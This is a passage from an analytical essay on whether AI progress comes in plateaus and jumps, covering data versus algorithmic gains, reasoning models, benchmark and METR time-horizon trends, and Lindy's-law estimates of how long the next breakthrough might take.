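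A much older network provides some indirect evidence. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, the same general type as AlexNet, to read handwritten digits. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt it in 2022. According to Ho and colleagues, the error rate fell by 60% when he modernised the loss function, the optimiser and the regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its examples) but kept the network the same size.

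So better training methods made a substantial difference over three decades, even without a larger network. But the central idea already worked in 1989, which makes AlexNet look more like an old algorithm that finally had enough compute and data than a new one. LeCun also emphasized hardware and data in explaining the 2012 result. AlexNet may still have contained an important algorithmic advance, but we can't tell how large it was from Karpathy's figure, which measures errors rather than compute.

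Dating the breakthrough to 1989 rather than 2012 changes both the apparent length of the plateau and its apparent cause. If the breakthrough came in 2012, researchers had waited a long time for someone to have the idea. If it came in 1989, they already had the idea and were waiting for faster computers. Hiring more researchers might have produced the idea sooner, but would probably have done much less to shorten the wait for faster computers.

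### How much came from better data?

Most studies count better training data as algorithmic progress or can't separate the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate them. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest.

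This is consistent with the large role Gundlach and colleagues give the transformer, because Patel and Han's first recipe, GPT-2, already used one. The two studies suggest that after the transformer was adopted, improvements to the network were modest and developers gained more by cleaning and selecting their text. The data gains came from several changes, including scraping far more of the web and training a classifier to predict which pages would be useful.

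However, the benchmark probably favours data work. It tests English prose, so adding computer code, patents or legal opinions to the training text may improve scores little. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes all three, scored below those trained on the simpler 2019 data. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from messier text. Some changes to the network matter because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

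Patel and Han's data and recipe improvements also overlap a great deal in the compute they save, much like the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the separate gains can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying them would give a total of about 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on benchmark scores, rather than the compute they save, roughly add.

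Progress in data may also have a more definite limit than progress in network design. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selected from the same archive of the web, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so well. Patel and Han leave open whether text written by other models can extend the supply.

### Many small steps, and the years since 2023

Lists of innovations can make progress look more evenly spread than it was. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found 36 pre-training innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett catalogued how much compute researchers used to develop each innovation but did not measure how much it helped, so one of the 36 could have produced most of the gain. The list gives one entry each to the transformer and to RMSNorm, the simpler normalisation method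 that gained 9% in the small-scale tests.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest that began in 2024, is better evidence for steady improvement. Programmers try to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. In about the first eight months, some 20 records cut the time from 45 minutes to three. No record cut the previous time by more than about a third, so none accounted for more than about 15% of the total speedup, measured on a log scale.

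This is how progress should look if many small ideas add up. But the contest started with a transformer and kept the scale small, so it was unlikely to reveal another change like the transformer. It also rewarded shorter running time rather than fewer operations, so faster code counted as much as better learning. The contest shows that small steps can add up quickly within one paradigm, but it doesn't show that they could have replaced the step that created the paradigm.

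The later benchmark study by Ho and colleagues is too imprecise to show individual steps for commercial models since 2023. As a check, they looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, but the rates of improvement again varied widely. They also had too few suitable models to test whether gains depended on scale, which is the most important question given Gundlach and colleagues' results.

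Direct comparisons between models also make it hard to isolate the gain from any one breakthrough. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while a Llama model with similar or worse performance took about 31 million, or 11 times as many. The two developers used different chips and data, and DeepSeek also adopted lower-precision arithmetic, a new attention method and a mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with at most a twofold gain, so it is unlikely to explain the difference alone.

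The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022–2024 as mostly a time of scaling up, with larger changes to architectures and optimisers starting to appear afterwards. That would fit the end of a plateau, but the essay doesn't measure how much the newer changes contributed.

Pre-training may no longer be the most likely source of the next large gain. Patel and Han observe that much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

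## Do AI capabilities show plateaus and jumps?

Forecasts of human-level AI depend more on what the best systems can do at each date than on how efficiently they are trained. Those capabilities reflect compute and data as well as algorithms. But if a few breakthroughs matter as much as the plateau view claims, the largest should also be visible in the record of capabilities.

### Benchmark records up to 2021

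*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) begins with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, because it provides long series of records. The paper covers 1,731 world records in 25 categories. Successive records tended to bring smaller improvements, with the relative improvement roughly inversely proportional to the number of records before it.

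They then fitted a similar model to machine learning, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted each error rate to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one. If $\ell_t$ is the log odds for the $t$-th record on a benchmark, the model is

$$\ln(\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}) = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon.$$

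Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the first improvement, $\beta$ sets how quickly later ones shrink, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.57, so the typical improvement shrinks by about a third each time the number of records doubles. The standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ was about 1.1. An improvement is at least ten times the typical size when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which happens about 1.6% of the time. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one improvement in fifty is this large.

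That is still fairly often for a whole field, since it allows up to 30 such improvements among the 1,552. But each improvement concerns a single benchmark, and no benchmark had more than 13, which is too few to reveal a long plateau followed by a jump. Erdil and Sevilla also left out changes in the rate of progress. In a few of the speedrunning series, slow progress suddenly sped up, but no series seemed to have two such breaks, so there were too few to model. This is a serious gap, because the plateau view predicts something closer to a change of rate than to one unusually large record.

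The timing of the records provides some evidence too. If competitors made random attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last. The actual waits stayed about the same or lengthened slowly in both machine learning and speedrunning. The search model described earlier predicts this when effort grows exponentially. However, Erdil and Sevilla point out that such a model can fit almost any series of records if one can choose any rate of attempts.

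### Reasoning models

The largest recent candidate for a jump came after these data end. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is an ordinary language model trained further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and the training program checks the results and adjusts the model's weights to make successful reasoning more likely. The finished model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and longer reasoning usually leads to better answers.

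In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain. They first fitted an S-curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute within one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Then they used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

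If better algorithms normally cut the compute needed to a third each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress. That is large enough to call reasoning models a breakthrough, though far smaller than the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain is algorithmic, since reasoning models also cost more to run. One side points out that these models beat their predecessors even with extended thinking switched off. Ho and Berg used this to divide up the gain by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking. They attributed about half the gain on a log scale to training and half to longer thinking, or a factor of about three each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many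 tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training may also come from using more compute at run time. Extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. The comparison also assumes that the newer model is just the older one with reasoning training, which Ho and Berg consider plausible but can't confirm.

The other side sees reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make better use of extra compute on each answer. For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If reasoning spares the developer a run ten times as large, it saves $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 20,000 extra tokens of thinking take $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per answer. After about 13 billion answers, the extra thinking has used as much compute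 as the developer saved. The compute-equivalent gain leaves this out because it counts only training. Still, ordinary models probably couldn't have made such good use of 20,000 extra tokens, so it seems fair to credit the new method with most of the new ability, even though using that ability takes a lot of compute.

The gain is also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models pulled far ahead in competition mathematics, but hardly at all in writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. One likely reason is that a computer can easily check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story.

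### A small jump and a steeper slope

Individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index. The index grew out of the 38-benchmark scale built by Ho and colleagues, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Index score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | No |
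| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | No |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Yes |

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. This jump is tiny compared with the ten years of progress that AI Impacts looks for. The steeper slope soon mattered more than the jump. If the older line is extended to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points, and the initial jump accounts for a quarter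 of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared this two-line description with seven others, including a single line and several smooth, accelerating curves. It fitted each one to early data and checked how well the fit predicted the next six months. The two-line description did best overall on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a combined mathematics score, though some smooth curves also did well. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning coding test called WeirdML V2, a single line did best. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

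Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change at 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That is five months before o1, the first reasoning model, and the 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before o1. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the analysis required the two lines to meet and so couldn't represent a jump. The two lines from the September data don't have to meet, and they would cross around February 2024 if the reasoning line were extended backwards. A method that allows only a bend could therefore place the change in early 2024 even if progress jumped and steepened in September 2024.

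Progress may have paused in 2023. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year apart, but their scores differ by only 0.3 points. In the year after Claude 3 Opus, the best models without reasoning improved by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one, and part of the apparent acceleration may be the end of the pause. The pause is uncertain because GPT-4's score has a 90% range of 121 to 130. Even if it was real, it may only reflect how long OpenAI's rivals took to catch up.

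The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index with IQ, whose points don't represent equal amounts of intelligence. The same is true of index points, which depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. If a point near 150 represents less ability than a point near 130, progress could look faster without being faster. An independent measure with a more natural unit would help settle this.

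### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of software, machine-learning and security tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

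METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how long the horizon took to double.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 196 days for the new tasks relies on old estimates for models from before 2023. A doubling every 196 days is about 3.6-fold growth a year, and a doubling every 89 days is 17-fold. Both sets of tasks show faster growth among recent models, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain because it depends on the tasks and on a small number of models. Whether 2023 looks like a pause also depends on the tasks. On the old ones, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer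 than the March version, but on the new ones the two versions are almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

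The best models crossed most of this easy stretch during 2024, which might explain the acceleration. If so, growth should have slowed once they were past it. On METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. It then doubled about every 113 days until Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours in November 2025. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so these rates aren't exact. But growth didn't slow noticeably on the harder stretch, which suggests that underlying ability was improving faster in 2025 than in 2024.

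The faster slope may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay on the same data, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by raising the total by 9%. If it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Spending on reinforcement learning would then slow to the general pace of compute growth, but it would not stop growing.

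METR's longest measurements can't yet show whether this has happened. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few tasks are hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another, and METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. Even the measurement for Claude Opus 4.5, well below the 16-hour limit, had a range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The tasks alone could therefore produce a plateau or a jump at the top of the chart.

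### The "wall" of late 2024

The forecast that progress would hit a wall was clearly wrong for AI in general. In November 2024, AFP described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that progress was slowing, but the first reasoning models had already come out two months earlier. The best score on Epoch's index had risen by 10 points in the 18 months from GPT-4 to o1-mini. It then rose by 16 points in about a year, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro.

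This was partly true of pre-training. GPT-4.5, the last model to set a record among those without reasoning, came out two months after o1 but scored five points lower. But it scored two points above the trend for models of its kind, so pre-training was still improving when reasoning models overtook it. That is evidence against a ceiling at that level, and it fits the pattern that Christiano expects, in which a replacement arrives before the old method stops improving.

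The episode is weaker evidence of how long the next wait might be, since the timely arrival of reasoning models doesn't show that the next replacement will come as promptly. An observer in November 2024 could reasonably have noticed that gains from pre-training were getting more expensive. The mistake was to assume that no other source of gains would take over, when OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model.

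### A benchmark that leapt

A single benchmark can give the misleading impression of a long plateau followed by a breakthrough. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

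The index rose at its usual rate even as scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the index, and Claude Opus 5, released five and a half months later, scored 161.6, a rise of 14 points a year. Between the same two models, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose 60-fold from 0.5%. Epoch AI put Astra at about 167 on the index, within the range of 162 to 171 that its trend implied for that week.

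Both can be accurate, since a test that starts out too hard for every model hides steady progress at first and exaggerates it later. The jump may also reflect a specific skill, much as in Michaud and colleagues' model of separate skills. Such a skill would barely move the index, because a broad average gives little weight to any one test.

The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Those methods may be a useful invention, but a chart that mixed the two set-ups would show a 37-point jump even though the model had not changed.

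### Readings from November 2026

More recent measurements raise the possibility of a second acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of the index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

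This evidence depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the slope of the trend. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. The evidence from those models would be more convincing if METR could publish its full analysis, but Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

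Public data are ambiguous. On Epoch's index, the record score rose 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and 18 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5. But GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the trend, so measuring from it exaggerates the later growth. Epoch's straight line implies a record of about 170 by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A score well above that range would be better evidence of another acceleration than any line fitted to past models.

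*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest results. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

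Company data point to a similar gap. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in everyday research than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. It did still grow, and four months of data from one company can't establish a plateau. But METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole work than when automatic tests do. Reinforcement learning may therefore have sped up progress mainly on work that a computer can check.

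## If human-level AI needs another breakthrough, how long is the wait?

METR's latest results don't settle whether models will learn judgment from more of the same training or whether that will take a new training method. Many researchers expect that a new method will be needed. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the capable coding agents of late 2025 came out, so some might answer differently now. The question also didn't cover how large a breakthrough would be needed, and the length of the wait depends heavily on that.

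### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun wants to replace language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unimportant detail, rather than predicting the next word or pixel. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and can try out actions in simulation first. One version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, has enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun has since left Meta to build such *world models* at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers language models a dead end.

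Driving shows the gap LeCun hopes to close. Transformer's writer, who grew up in Florida, needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation, and may still drive in circles for no clear reason. The comparison is a little unfair because a teenager has also spent 16 years watching things move, but LeCun wants machines to learn in just that way.

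Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped build AlexNet, calls 2020–2025 an age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion but hasn't disclosed its method. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports a rumour that its first model updates its own weights as it reads, whereas existing models lose what they've read when a conversation ends. The rumour rests on an anonymous model and an investor's remarks, so it's weak evidence that anyone has solved this problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, puts his hopes in hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based methods, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

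Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought the missing ability was learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work involves deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job, and the next laboratory will prepare its slides differently. He defined AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expected it in a decade or two.

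Patel guessed that human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years, but he didn't expect it to come from one breakthrough. He compared this kind of learning to learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and later models have done steadily better. If that comparison is right, AI can lack an essential ability without being on a plateau, because developers can improve the ability a little with each model.

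Within a year, Patel (2026) had changed his mind about the date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. In 2025, he had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could find the algorithm for AGI. Since then, AI has solved many open mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields, and he thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. He seems to have changed his mind more about how quickly somebody will find the missing pieces than about whether any are missing.

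In early 2025, Thane Ruthenis made firmer predictions in *A Bear Case*. He thought only a few insights were missing, that finding them would take "5-15 years, at a rough guess", and that the decisive one might be just a slight change to existing designs. He also predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over much to work that is hard to check. That prediction has held up fairly well so far, but his expectation that software agents would keep breaking down on complex projects has held up badly.

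He said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. According to Patel, an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Whether this counts as solving mathematics is debatable. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields.

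### The case for carrying on

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying the newest ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change of mood mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he can tell, nobody had made progress in the meantime on continual learning, world models or any other supposed obstacle. Developers had used more data, compute and reinforcement learning, and the model now made few enough mistakes per step to finish long jobs.

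This is a good reason to distrust lists of missing abilities, including Patel's from the same December. But programming is close to the best case for current methods, since a computer can test the results. On less tidy work, Wiblin finds that AI has gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now make about $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI system put in charge of a real café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months, though many people also lose money on cafés. Wiblin knows of no test that can measure whether the gap between tidy and messy work is shrinking, which is the important question.

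Christiano has also moved towards earlier dates. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Wiblin, he wrote that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against its coming soon. Transformer goes further and calls the case against scaling little more than a hunch, which seems too harsh given the café.

Wiblin expects the AI industry to be buying a huge fraction of the world's chips by 2030. After that, developers could no longer increase training compute as quickly by taking chips from other uses. If present methods haven't reached human level by then, the arrival of human-level AI will depend more on new ideas.

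### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, then asks how large a breakthrough AGI would require. The human brain is a neural network, so he thinks AGI will very likely be one too, and will probably use deep learning. On LeCun's view, the field went wrong only at the transformer, so its replacement would have to be about as important as the transformer. On Marcus's view, the breakthrough might have to be as important as deep learning.

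To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will typically last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with a geyser in another Astral Codex Ten post. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, it may well erupt within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, it almost certainly won't, because you would have to have arrived in the last hour of a cycle lasting about 100,000 years.

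The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at a random moment in the wait. Suppose $T$ years have passed since the last breakthrough, and they make up a fraction $u$ of the whole wait. At a random moment, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole wait is $T/u$, so the remaining wait is longer than $t$ years whenever $u$ is below $T/(T+t)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{more than } t \text{ further years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

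This probability is one half when $t = T$, so the median wait equals the time elapsed. It is three quarters when $t = T/3$, so there is a 25% chance of the breakthrough within that time. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three. By Alexander's dating, deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a median wait of sixteen more years and a 25% chance within about five.

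Alexander concludes that even people who insist AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that somebody develops one in the next three to five years. That is about as soon as people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will arrive. The same formula gives a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years to arrive, and a 25% chance that something as important as deep learning takes more than 48. His argument is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is far away, but it gives little reason to expect AGI soon.

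### Which landmark starts the clock?

The wait depends almost entirely on which past advance the next breakthrough has to match. The table applies the formula to four landmarks from Alexander's list and to the mid-1980s training method that the list omits.

| The next advance must match | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
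| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Training many layers (mid-1980s) | About 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 11% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 7% |

The top row could apply if Ruthenis is right that a slight change might be enough, but a row nearer the bottom is a better fit if AI needs a new foundation. The rule estimates when the next breakthrough of a given size will come, but that breakthrough might not supply what AI lacks. For example, a major new planning method might not improve AI's ability to learn on the job.

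Lindy's law would pass a test against any past gap, so its success on those gaps is no evidence that it describes research. For the gap in Alexander's list between 1967 and 2010, the rule would have given a median date of 1987 if applied in 1977, which was 23 years too early. Applied in 2007, it would have given 2047, which was 37 years too late. However long a gap is, the median is too early throughout the first half and too late throughout the second, so it errs in each direction half the time, as a median should. This makes the rule a sensible default for somebody who knows nothing else.

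A forecaster can do a bit better by using all the landmarks instead of only the last one. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely in advance. If there have been $n$ landmarks in $T$ years, counting the one that opens the period, then

$$P(\text{more than } t \text{ further years}) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n}.$$

With $n = 1$, this is Lindy's law. Alexander's six landmarks over about 70 years give a median wait of 8.6 years for the next one, with a 25% chance that it comes within 3.4 years. If only neural networks, deep learning and the transformer count as large enough, the median is 18 years, with a 25% chance within seven. These results are close to Alexander's, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact date of a single paper. But four of his six landmarks fall in the last 16 years, and those four alone give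 a median of three years. Six landmarks are too few to tell whether breakthroughs have become more frequent or recent advances look more important now than they will in 2060.

### If the rate were known

Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of making the breakthrough they need, so the average wait is five years. The median wait is then 3.5 years, no matter how long ago the last breakthrough was, because the chance is the same every year. Lindy's law gives a different answer only because the rate is unknown, and each year without a breakthrough suggests that it is low.

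AI might lack two things instead of one. If each takes five years on average and researchers can't start on the second until they have the first, the chance of finding both within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-t/5}\left(1 + \frac{t}{5}\right).$$

The chance of making two breakthroughs within five years, one after the other, is 26%, compared with 63% for a single breakthrough. The median wait for both is 8.4 years. If separate teams can look for both at once, the median falls to 6.1 years and the chance within five years rises to 40%. The current list of missing pieces allows for this, since LeCun's company can work on world models while others work on continual learning, though the two might not fit together.

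Effort isn't constant, however. If more people and more compute raise the yearly rate continuously by 30% a year, starting from 20%, the median wait $t$ for one breakthrough satisfies

$$\frac{0.2}{0.3}\left(e^{0.3t} - 1\right) = \ln 2,$$

which gives 2.4 years instead of 3.5. Growth makes a larger difference when the wait would otherwise be long. If the starting rate is only 5% a year, it cuts the median from 14 years to 5.5.

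But researchers may use up the easier ideas first. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, which means that what each researcher achieves fell by about 7% a year. The table shows how the wait would change if effort in AI stopped growing and ideas became harder to find at that rate.

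| Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Median wait for one | Median wait for two in sequence | Chance of two within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 3.5 years | 8.4 years | 26% |
| Starts at 20% and grows 30% a year | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 67% |
| Starts at 20% and falls 7% a year | 4.0 years | 12.6 years | 21% |

In the last case, there is also a 6% chance that researchers never find one. But the number of people working on chips grew about as fast as the problem got harder, so chips kept improving at a steady pace. In Kortum's search model, too, exponential growth in effort produces records at a constant rate. If AI research works like this, the top row is the best guide, even though the field is growing quickly.

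Alexander largely accepts this. He thinks fields usually add researchers just fast enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant. But he adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI itself will soon contribute, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. Kortum's model partly supports him. If the growth of effort rises from 10% to 30% a year and stays there, records gradually become three times as frequent, then level off at that rate.

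"Upper limit" is still too strong, because total effort isn't the same as effort on alternatives. Alexander himself argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while adding compute to the current one still improves results. If so, most of the new researchers have been improving language models, and nobody has replaced the transformer in nine years partly because there was little need to. Good alternatives may already exist unused, as he believes, or very few people may have looked for them. Patel recounts a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer itself two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified attention as a better way to pass information across long texts.

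### From the idea to human-level AI

A breakthrough needs time to mature before it has much effect. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seven years after OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. Alexander expects existing data centres to shorten this delay, since developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. That seems plausible for an idea that runs well on the same chips. A robot that learns by acting in the world might use them less efficiently, because it has to wait for the result of each action.

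The next breakthrough may also have been invented already, in which case part of the wait is over. In 2017, the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and few people saw it as the foundation of general AI. JEPA, or something more obscure, could be in the same position now.

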